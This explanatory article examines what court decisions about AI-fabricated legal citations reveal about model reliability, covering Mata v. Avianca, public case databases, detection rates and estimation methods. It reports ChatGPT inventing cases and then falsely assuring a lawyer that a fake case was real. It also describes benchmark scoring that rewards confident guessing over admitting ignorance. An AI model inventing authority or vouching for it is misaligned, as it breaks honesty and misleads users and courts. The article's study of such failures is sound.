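# Court filings with fabricated citations as evidence of how reliable AI models are

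## How an invented citation gets from a model into a court record

A fabricated citation in a court filing refers to a judicial decision that does not exist, or combines a case name and reference number that do not belong together. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted such citations in growing numbers, mostly after using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to research or draft their papers. Computer scientists use the term "hallucination" for false content that a model presents as fact. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 one public list held 2,203 court matters in which judges had written about hallucinated legal authority.

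A list of court decisions about fabricated citations counts only the failures that somebody noticed. It doesn't give an error rate, which also requires the total number of AI-assisted filings or AI-generated citations. The decisions are still tempting evidence of how reliable AI models are in ordinary use, because the users are real, the work matters to them, and a lawyer on the other side has a motive to check it. How much we can infer about the error rate from these decisions depends on what happens between a model's output and a judge's decision.

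### The parts of a citation

US lawyers cite cases in a more or less fixed form. Romig's *The Indigo Book* (2022), a free guide to that form, includes this real example (minus an "Inc." after the company's name):

*Selmon v. Hasbro Bradley*, 669 F. Supp. 1267, 1272-73 (S.D.N.Y. 1987)

The citation begins with the parties' names. The next part gives the volume and page where the decision begins, here volume 669 of the Federal Supplement, page 1267. The Federal Supplement is a "reporter", a series of volumes that collects court decisions, and it covers federal trial courts. The numbers 1272-73 are the pincite, the pages on which the cited passage appears. The parentheses contain the court, here the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, and the year.

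All this exists so that a reader can find the decision, which makes a citation unusually easy to check for anyone with access to the reporter or a database. It is also easy to get wrong in a way that looks right. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had ChatGPT models draft legal documents, and one of the citations that came back was "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". There is a case at volume 995, page 348 of that reporter. It is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

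Other errors appear in filings that cite real cases correctly. A filing may attribute a quotation to a decision that does not contain it (a false quotation), or cite a case for a proposition it does not support (a misrepresentation). Looking up the citation does not expose either error, so somebody has to read the decision.

### Why a model can produce a well-formed citation to nothing

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training gives very different results for regular patterns and arbitrary facts. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows common patterns. A little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has not seen it in training can still produce a date in the right format.

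Their examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, but the argument applies easily to case law. Citations follow the same form throughout legal writing, so a model has plenty of examples from which to learn it. The link between a case's name and its page is arbitrary, and nothing in the name *Selmon v. Hasbro Bradley* indicates that the case is in volume 669. A much-cited landmark case appears many times in the training text, while an obscure one may appear once or never.

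Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on the rate of the resulting errors. They used the model as a yes-or-no classifier that counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, it generates false statements at a rate at least about twice the rate at which the classifier misjudges statements. When no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the classifier makes many errors, and the model therefore generates many false statements. For arbitrary facts, the lower bound is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors.

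That result covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, and they could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". On this account, the way models are scored discourages that. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 and an abstention scores zero, so developers who select for high scores favor models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports that on a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini,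 which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Subtracting nine points for a wrong answer reverses the incentive, because the same 10% guess then has an expected score of minus eight. Legal work is closer to this rule, since a lawyer who is missing a citation has to search some more, while one who files an invented citation can be sanctioned.

The account explains why models tend to hallucinate, but not how often any given model invents a case. Kalai and colleagues also reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer from a database and decline when the database has no answer. The tendency does show up in legal material. Demir removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had held and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

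### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first high-profile case shows the route from prompt to judgment in unusual detail. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss the claim as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for "a super search engine", according to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

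Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue the point, and its response cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings", and more cases. None of those requests allowed for the possibility that no such cases existed. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

On March 1, 2023, Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, who unlike Schwartz could appear in that court, signed and filed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they could not locate most of the cases, listed seven of them, and added that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. The court ran its own search and could not find some of the cases either. On April 11 and 12, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

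The lawyers could have withdrawn the brief at any point up to then. Schwartz testified that he had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and had not found it. On April 25 they nevertheless filed an affidavit with what purported to be copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions. The "Varghese" opinion had a plausible reporter citation (925 F.3d 1339), a docket number and the names of three real judges. The docket number belonged to another case, the citation led to a decision of a different appeals court, and Castel described the legal analysis as "gibberish". The opinion also cited other decisions that do not exist, and real ones that lacked the words it quoted or had nothing to do with the point.

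At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The response was that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. He first admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. On June 22 Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

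Castel's finding of bad faith relied heavily on what the lawyers did after the warnings. He wrote that if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply, "the record now would look quite different". There might have been no sanctions opinion, and the same ChatGPT output might have gone uncounted.

Castel attached the fake opinion to his own as an appendix. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its full text and added links to the citations inside it. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image.

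### From filings to recorded cases

*Mata* is now a recorded case, meaning a decision that discusses hallucinated material in a filing and that someone has entered in a public list, whether or not the judge imposed a sanction. Several things had to happen for it to become one, and a failure at any step would have kept it off the list. Written as a product:

recorded cases = *N* × *a* × *e* × *m* × *d* × *r*

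- *N* is the number of filings in the courts and the period that the list covers.
- *a* is the share of those filings that people draft with AI.
- *e* is the chance that an AI-assisted draft contains at least one hallucinated authority.
- *m* is the chance that the filer misses the error, or has doubts and files anyway.
- *d* is the detection rate, the chance that the opponent, the court or anyone else notices an error once it is in a filing.
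- *r* is the chance that a decision reports the error and a list finds that decision.

Each chance applies only to the filings that got through the previous step. The model's reliability mainly affects *e*, which also depends on what the user asks for and how many citations the draft contains. Suppose a model fabricates a share *q* of all the citations it generates (its per-citation error rate) and the errors are independent. A draft with *k* citations then contains at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* were 1%, for example, that probability would be about 10% for a draft with ten citations and 26% for a draft with thirty.

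The formula also simplifies in other ways. Fabricated citations, false quotations and misrepresentations each have their own values of *e*, *m* and *d*, since some are much easier to spot than others. The lists count decisions, so *Mata* counts once although its lawyers submitted six invented opinions. People can also make up citations without a model, and Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 federal court order from Puerto Rico that discussed one. They describe such fabrications as rare before language models, so the product should still capture most of what the lists contain.

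This table uses invented figures as an illustration. Between the two years, the model's error rate halves, its use triples, and everything else stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share drafted with AI (*a*) | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a draft contains an error (*e*) | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the filer misses it (*m*) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that someone notices (*d*) | 40% | 40% |
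| Chance that a decision reports it and a list finds it (*r*) | 25% | 25% |
| Recorded cases | 500 | 750 |

If use of a model triples while the rate at which it invents citations halves, recorded cases rise by half. Anyone who read the count as a measure of the model would wrongly conclude that it had become worse.

There were 100,000 AI-assisted filings in the first year and 300,000 in the second, so recorded cases per AI-assisted filing fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. This correctly shows that the error rate is falling, but the figures are only a twentieth of the true rate, because one faulty draft in twenty (50% × 40% × 25%) ends up on the list. Recovering *e* would also require estimates of *m*, *d* and *r*. Even the trend is reliable only while the product of those three stays constant, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Judges who have read about *Mata* may check more citations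 than they used to, and so may lawyers before they file.

The first factor can also change. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, and therefore the work of checking them, even if hallucination rates fall. They compare this to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it.

The list would also grow from 500 to 750 if the model and its use stayed the same in the second year but the detection rate rose from 40% to 60% because courts had started to look. As UNC Law Library put it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Nobody could tell from the totals alone whether the model had improved, as in the first version of the second year, or stayed the same, as in this one. Interpreting any rise or fall in recorded cases therefore requires knowing which of the six factors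 changed.

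## What the public case lists count

Most published figures for recorded cases come from a website that one researcher, Damien Charlotin, maintains. He is a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po. In April 2025, while teaching a class about the limits of language models in law, he realized how little data there was on hallucinations and began to collect court decisions about them. His database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Demir's October figure of 2,203 also comes from this database.

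### How a decision gets onto Charlotin's list

In a footnote to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin sets two conditions for including a case. The court must discuss the use of AI, "whether established or merely alleged", in more than a passing reference. It must also have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this "a judgment call on my part". He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

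Each entry gives the case, court, date and type of party, usually a lawyer or a pro se litigant (a person who represents themselves). It also gives the AI tool, the number of hallucinations of each kind, the outcome and any monetary penalty.

Some of the oldest entries fit the rule only loosely. One, titled "Unknown case", concerns a May 2023 incident in Manchester that a legal newspaper reported. Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether any court issued a formal decision. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from the same month, the judges wrote that the cited authorities did not exist and that Mr. Nash had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. A Brazilian entry involves no legal citation. A lawyer sent the country's electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and the court fined him for bad-faith litigation.

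Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He told Robert that the list covers American courts especially well because their records are easier to get. Coverage elsewhere can depend on very few sources. When the list had 1,522 cases, the newest was from May 29, 2026. Six of the latest 50 entries were from Canada, and Charlotin credited all six to one source, Courtready. If Courtready stopped sending him decisions, the number of new Canadian entries could fall even if Canadian courts were seeing just as many cases.

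### Growth, and the apparent decline in 2026

The list passed 700 cases in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 and reported that courts had written about 90% of those decisions in 2025. By then Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September. The total reached 1,455 on May 17, 2026 and 2,184 on October 10, an average of about five new cases a day since December. It then grew by about three and a half cases a day, to 2,334 in late November.

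Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026 and counted the American entries. There were 1,492, of which 885 involved pro se litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer entries rose steeply from year to year:

| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 12 | 361 |

One more lawyer entry had no date. Vaquill did not break down the pro se entries by year, but the split between lawyer and pro se entries seems to have been stable during 2026. At the start of June, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US entries on the list, about 60% of them pro se, and the pro se share in the October figures was 59%.

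Charlotin's worldwide figures, by contrast, fell during 2026. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete, though. The four figures add up to 1,390 of the 2,334 cases. If they go by the date of the decision, the other 944 cases were decided in 2025 or earlier, but the list had only about 719 cases in mid-December 2025. At five or six a day, decisions from the rest of December would explain fewer than a hundred of the extra 225. The others, well over a hundred, would be older decisions added late.

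Early 2026 shows the same pattern. In May, Charlotin estimated in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. By November, the counts for the first two quarters were both well above that range. The third-quarter count may rise in the same way. The fourth-quarter count covers 54 of 92 days, and at the same pace the full quarter would reach about 200, before any late additions.

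There may still be a real decline. The number of cases Charlotin adds per day has also fallen since October, and late entry doesn't explain that, because a late case counts on the day he adds it. He might, however, be putting less effort into the database. As early as December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that keeping it up was "really starting to feel a bit too much". The slowdown could therefore come from the courts or from Charlotin, and only a slowdown in the courts would have anything to do with the models.

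People who agree on the numbers draw opposite conclusions from them. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a sanctions decision of a federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's count of 239 US cases involving lawyers and concluded that the problem "is getting worse—not better". Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". Elrod was looking at growth, and the number of recorded cases involving lawyers had grown. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had analyzed 114 US lawyer cases from the database in October 2025, as she reported on the Stanford CIS website. Charlotin was talking about the total, and whether 2,334 cases is a lot depends on the number of AI-assisted filings, which his database does not cover.

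### Sanctions, errors and proof of AI use

The total includes cases in which the court imposed no sanction, though journalists and lawyers often treat it as a count of sanctions. In Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), Jukka Ruohonen of the University of Southern Denmark searched 719 entries for wording that indicated an outcome. About 28% had led to warnings, 19% to fines and 2% to the dismissal of a case. In another 2%, the court imposed no sanction. About half of the entries fell into none of these four groups. Ruohonen also advised treating the details with caution because Charlotin had not openly documented how he collected the data.

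Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May, twelve were warnings and eleven had no outcome. Five were orders to show cause, in which a judge tells someone to explain why the court should not sanction them, so the final outcome was still open. Only five had a monetary amount. In one Ohio case, the outcome was that the court treated the citation as unverified.

Lawyers face penalties that pro se litigants do not, such as suspension from practice, but Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 20%. Of the 587 entries, 158 had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill notes that these figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which can be much larger. According to Bloomberg Government, the largest amounts result from opponents learning to ask for the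 cost of contesting an AI-tainted filing.

The size of the penalty has little to do with how badly the model failed. An Ohio appeals court fined a pro se litigant $100 in a case for which Charlotin lists five fabricated citations. A lawyer in an Oklahoma divorce case faced $22,749 in sanctions and costs for what Charlotin lists as one fabrication and one misrepresentation. In *Fletcher*, Elrod and two other judges identified 21 errors in one brief and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. As in *Mata*, the penalty depended heavily on what the lawyer did after the court asked questions. The judges wrote that they would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

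The number of entries also differs from the number of errors. *Mata* is a single entry with 18 listed items: ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. One lawsuit can also produce several entries. Three of the 50 newest entries had a "(2)" after the case name, and the outcome of one of these, *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho*, was "Warning (again)". Two other entries among the 50 did not specify any kind of hallucination. A rate based on the number of entries would therefore be a rate of decisions, and converting it into a rate of false citations would require information that many decisions leave out.

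Canadian data give some idea of how much is missing. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) counted at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. In 54 of those decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so the 211 must come mostly or entirely from the other 57, at roughly three or four each. If the 54 involved about as many, the total would be between 300 and a little over 400. This estimate is rough, because judges may be more likely to list the fictitious cases when there are many, or when there are few enough to fit in a sentence.

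Finally, an entry often does not establish that anyone used AI. In 321 of the 587 US lawyer entries (55%), the tool field contains "Implied", which presumably means that AI use was inferred from what the court wrote. Another 145 have "Unidentified", and only 117 name a tool. Among the 50 newest entries worldwide, 39 had "Implied". The share was higher for pro se litigants (27 of 30) than for lawyers (12 of 20), perhaps because judges more often demand an explanation from a lawyer.

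An entry may list the AI tool as "Unidentified" even when there is fairly good evidence that AI was used. In *Williamson v. Meyers*, a Delaware case, the plaintiff conceded that a fictitious citation had probably come from AI, but the entry says "Unidentified" because nobody named the product. In *Fletcher*, the court found that the lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of her brief. She named several legal databases as her sources, including two AI products, and the judges did not determine which tool had produced the errors.

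Invented cases were rare before language models, so a citation to a case that does not exist is good evidence of AI use. A slightly wrong quotation or number is much weaker evidence. When Liu and colleagues tested software for checking citations, they found small mistakes in the original briefs they used. One brief cited "216 F.3d 659" when the correct volume was 276. Another misquoted a decision's phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". They classed these as typographic errors, though a judge who found either one today might well suspect a chatbot.

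### Other lists and their rules

Several other people and companies count similar decisions, each using a different rule. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who now builds a citation checker, searched publicly available Canadian decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify an authority. He included a decision whether or not the court blamed AI. In 82 of the 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had generated the fake cases. In the other 29, the court did not conclusively establish the source, so some or all of those 29 might not qualify under Charlotin's rule.

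The Canadian count is useful for checking the trend because Macintosh Zheng applied one search to the whole period from January 2024 to March 10, 2026. Charlotin started in April 2025 and had to find earlier decisions after the fact, so better coverage could explain part of the growth in his list. Macintosh Zheng found seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. The rise from 2024 to 2025 was elevenfold, compared with fifteenfold for US lawyers on Charlotin's list, so Charlotin's searching evidently does not explain all of the 2025 increase. Judges may also have become more explicit about fake citations that year, which would make the decisions easier to find with keywords.

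In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list that reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list includes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, and that being on it does not establish that anyone used AI. The number of entries may also differ from the number of separate judgments.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one case, which did not involve legal research, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a tear-jerking victim statement that would secure the highest sentence.

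The legal databases Lexis and Westlaw do not publish lists of decisions involving fabricated citations, but their editors attach a warning to these decisions, and subscribers can search for its text. UNC Law Library did this on June 5, 2026. Westlaw's notice describes the unverified citations as "likely generated by AI tools". A new notice Lexis was then introducing calls them "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and does not mention AI. Both companies attach their notices when a court discusses or cites a suspect authority. That could include decisions in which a judge quotes a fake citation from another case, as the *Fletcher* court did with "Varghese".

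| List | Count | Date or period | Does the rule require AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Hallucination Cases*, US entries | 1,058 decisions | Start of June 2026 | The court must address it, but may only imply it |
| Lexis warnings | 889 decisions | June 5, 2026 | Editors flag suspected hallucinations |
| Westlaw warnings | 797 decisions | June 5, 2026 | Editors consider it likely |
| Canadian count | 111 decisions | January 2024 to March 10, 2026 | No |
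| UK tracker | 100 entries | October 28, 2026 | No |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, England and Wales | At least 25 cases | 2026, to late November | Yes, but false citations are not required |

Across the lists, most of the people involved represent themselves. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports this for Charlotin's list as a whole. The share is about 60% in Charlotin's US entries, 64% on Lee's list and 78% in the Canadian decisions. Lee cautions that such shares describe his collection and don't show that one group makes more errors than another.

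The three American counts are closer for federal courts than for state courts. At the start of June, Charlotin had about 720 federal cases, compared with 673 warnings on Lexis (93% of his count) and 645 on Westlaw (90%). He had about 340 state cases, compared with 216 warnings on Lexis (64%) and 152 on Westlaw (45%). Federal decisions are apparently much easier to collect, so all three lists probably miss a larger share of state cases.

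Counts based on the warnings can also fail when the wording changes. The UNC librarian had set up an automatic alert for the Westlaw notice, and discovered that Westlaw had changed the wording only because the alert stopped working. A monthly count of alerts would have dropped to zero even if courts were still finding fake citations.

### Estimating the decisions that the lists miss

The overlap between two incomplete lists of the same things can indicate how many both lists miss. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. The next day they catch 80 fish, and 20 of them, or a quarter, are marked. The 100 marked fish are therefore probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, which puts the total at about 400.

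For two lists of decisions the formula is:

estimated total = (decisions on list A × decisions on list B) / decisions on both lists

With the June figures for Lexis and Westlaw, the top of the fraction is 889 × 797, or 708,533. UNC Law Library did not report how many decisions had both warnings, so the overlaps here are hypothetical. If 600 did, the estimated total would be about 1,181. The two databases together would have 1,086 different decisions (889 + 797 − 600), so about 95 would be missing from both. An overlap of 700 would give an estimated total of about 1,012, with about 26 missing from both.

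Charlotin's list, which had 1,058 US entries at about the same time, provides a check on this. If all three counts followed the same rule, an estimate of 1,012 would have to be too low. Any overlap above 669 would give a total smaller than his count. That would suggest that his rule includes decisions the editors would not flag, or that the formula's main assumption is wrong.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a decision more or less likely to be on the other. This is hard to believe for court decisions. A long federal sanctions opinion that names the fake cases is easy for everyone to find, while both companies may overlook a state court's footnote about a citation that the judge "could not locate". Suppose there are 1,200 decisions, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each list catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the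 hard ones, and within each half the lists are independent. Each list then has 660 decisions (540 easy and 120 hard), and 510 are on both (486 easy and 24 hard). The formula gives 660 × 660 / 510, or about 854, instead of 1,200. The two lists together already have 810 decisions, so the formula estimates that 44 are missing when 390 are.

Copying between lists also lowers the estimated total. If someone with a Westlaw alert sends each new flagged decision to Charlotin, the overlap between those two lists grows and the estimate shrinks. The formula will overestimate the total if whoever compares the lists fails to recognize one decision under two slightly different names. It will also overestimate if the lists specialize in different courts, because they will share few decisions. Researchers can reduce this second problem by making separate estimates for federal and state courts, but they would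 need to know the overlap for each.

Even a perfect capture-recapture estimate would cover only decisions that could have appeared on a list. The method can therefore help with only one part of *r*, the chance that a list finds a decision. It can't help with the chance that a decision reports the error, because a judge who notices a fake citation but doesn't mention it leaves nothing for Lexis, Westlaw or Charlotin to find. It can't help with the detection rate *d* either, because if neither the opponent nor the judge looks up an invented case, no decision reports the error and no list can include it.

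## Who notices, and which errors never reach a decision

Court orders about fabricated citations often describe who found an error and who had already missed it. They are good evidence that this can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does.

### The filer's own check

If a lawyer looks up every citation and removes the invented ones, the court never sees them. Court orders on fabricated citations therefore cover only filings where this check failed or never took place.

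In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a lawyer used AI to check his brief, but fabricated quotations still reached the California Court of Appeal. He was appealing his client's loss in an employment suit. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* recounts that he used ChatGPT to enhance the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words, and a few did not exist. The lawyer said he had not known that AI could invent legal authority. The judges believed him, but pointed out that he would have discovered the problem by reading the cases.

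Some filers find or hear about the error after filing. In *In re Prince Global Holdings*, a New York bankruptcy case, the opponent noticed invented citations in an emergency motion and told the filer. The filer then told the court, according to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). A less forthcoming filer might have submitted a corrected motion without saying why.

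Something like that nearly happened in the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Honl* (2026). The appellant's lawyers asked to replace their opening brief after the other side had answered it, and did not explain what had gone wrong. Chief Judge Lagesen compared the papers and found fabricated quotations in the brief on file. If the court had simply granted the request, there might have been no decision to list. Instead, Lagesen ordered the lawyers to pay the other side $8,044.25 in fees.

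### What opponents catch and miss

Opponents find many of these errors. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), an overview of recent decisions, describes a foreclosure appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which the bank's lawyers discovered that six cases in the borrower's opening brief did not exist. The borrower's lawyer kept citing fake cases after that warning, and the total reached 23. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute, the opponent reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case whose court papers appear on Docket Alarm, the plaintiff looked up a decision that the defense had cited on pretrial discovery and found an appeal about a criminal sentence.

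In *Noland*, by contrast, the defendants' lawyers answered the arguments and never told the court about the false quotations. They seem not to have known about them until the judges issued an order to show cause. The judges fined Noland's lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, and refused to award the defendants any of it because they had not alerted the court or documented their fees. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) describes this as possibly the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations.

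The government's lawyers missed even more errors in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, decided in June 2026. Heriberto Perez-Castillo was contesting his removal from the United States. About half of the cases cited in his opening brief either did not exist or came from other courts and were mislabeled as Seventh Circuit cases. The judges counted 24 false or untraceable quotations. The brief also said his children were settled in local schools, although all of them were over 25.

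The two sides had jointly asked the court to skip oral argument, but the judges found the errors while reviewing the case and put the argument back on the calendar. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, they then asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed the errors, and suggested that the government's brief would have been stronger if it had addressed the fabrications. The written opinion describes in detail how the court discovered the errors but doesn't mention that the government missed them, so a researcher who relied only on opinions would not learn of the government's failure.

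Perez-Castillo's lawyer did not review the brief he signed, which another lawyer had written. He had more than three weeks' warning before the argument. He then filed a revised version, also without reviewing it, and it still contained at least two of the invented quotations.

Two months earlier, the same court, the Seventh Circuit, had decided another immigration appeal, *Dec v. Mullin*. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist and included a false quotation. All three errors were in the section on the standard of review, which is how closely an appeals court should re-examine the earlier decision. The two sides did not dispute that standard. The judges wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" than the errors themselves.

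In all three appeals, the opponent had a winning argument that did not depend on the suspect citations. A decision of California's highest court contradicted Noland's main argument. Perez-Castillo had not raised a necessary point before the immigration appeals board, and a statute barred judges from reviewing the decision that Danuta Dec was challenging. A lawyer with an argument like that has little practical need to read the cases the other side cites. Opponents also read selectively. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a 2026 appeal over a sidewalk fall, the plaintiff's brief cited at least three cases that appear to be fictitious. UIC Law Library reports that the city's lawyer told the judges she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city.

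An opponent may also be relying on AI. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, two documents from the city and one from the plaintiff cited invented cases, according to FindLaw. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock found them after the court could not locate some of the authorities. Neither that article nor the Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) mentions an objection from either side.

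Each side in *Withers* had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI and a Mississippi lawyer who let the work be filed unchecked. The city's out-of-state lawyer was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output. On June 8, 2026, Aycock disqualified all four lawyers and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. Lawyers who don't check their own citations seem unlikely to check their opponents'. If AI drafting spreads to both sides of more lawsuits, opponents could become worse at noticing errors while errors become more common.

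### What the court adds

The judge and the judge's clerks get the next chance. Suppose *o* is the chance that the opponent notices an error, and *c* is the chance that the court notices one that the opponent has missed. The detection rate is then:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *o*)(1 − *c*)

For example, if opponents notice half of all faulty filings and courts notice a fifth of the rest, *d* is 60%. Every order in which a judge complains about an inattentive opponent comes from the filings that *c* covers.

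No order describes an error that both the opponent and the court missed, so the detection rate can't be calculated from decisions alone. Suppose opponents found 60 faulty filings and courts found another 40. The detection rate would be 50% if there were 200 faulty filings in total, but 10% if there were 1,000. To find out which is closer to the truth, somebody has to check filings in which nobody had reported a problem.

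Courts occasionally discover faulty filings that had gone unnoticed. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination case in Mississippi, lawyers admitted that one memorandum contained false citations. The junior lawyer who wrote it had drafted at least ten filings with hallucinations, NYSBA reports. The judge criticized the opponent for not pointing out the problem and ordered the firm to audit itself. Ten is far too many to assume for the average lawyer in the record, because courts rarely look so closely unless they already suspect a pattern. Still, one recorded case can represent many faulty filings, each of which can contain many errors.

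Judges are also reluctant to check citations. Liu and colleagues cite several decisions to support their view that opponents, clerks and judges are badly placed to do this checking for the filer. A real case is quick to find, but someone who finds nothing has to rule out a wrong volume number, a misspelled name and a gap in the database before concluding that the case does not exist.

### When the error is in the judge's own order

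Hallucinations have also entered judges' decisions. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities suit against the company CorMedix. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion contained made-up quotations, including statements attributed to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, against the policies of both the judge's chambers and the school, according to a letter from Neals quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Plaintiffs' lawyers in another securities case had cited the opinion as authority and later said they would withdraw the reference.

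Three weeks after Neals, Judge Henry Wingate of a federal court in Mississippi issued an order containing fictitious plaintiffs and quotations, and replaced it two days later. A clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity. According to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, the docketed order was an early draft that had skipped the usual review by several lawyers. The litigants found the errors in both cases. A lawyer who disagrees with an order is likely to read it closely.

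According to the timeline in the AI Incident Database, neither judge acknowledged the use of AI until October, in letters answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that he had also asked both judges to put their original orders back on the docket so that the public could see what had happened. Without a Senate inquiry, which few litigants can count on, the record might have contained two withdrawn rulings and no explanation.

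### From a noticed error to a published decision

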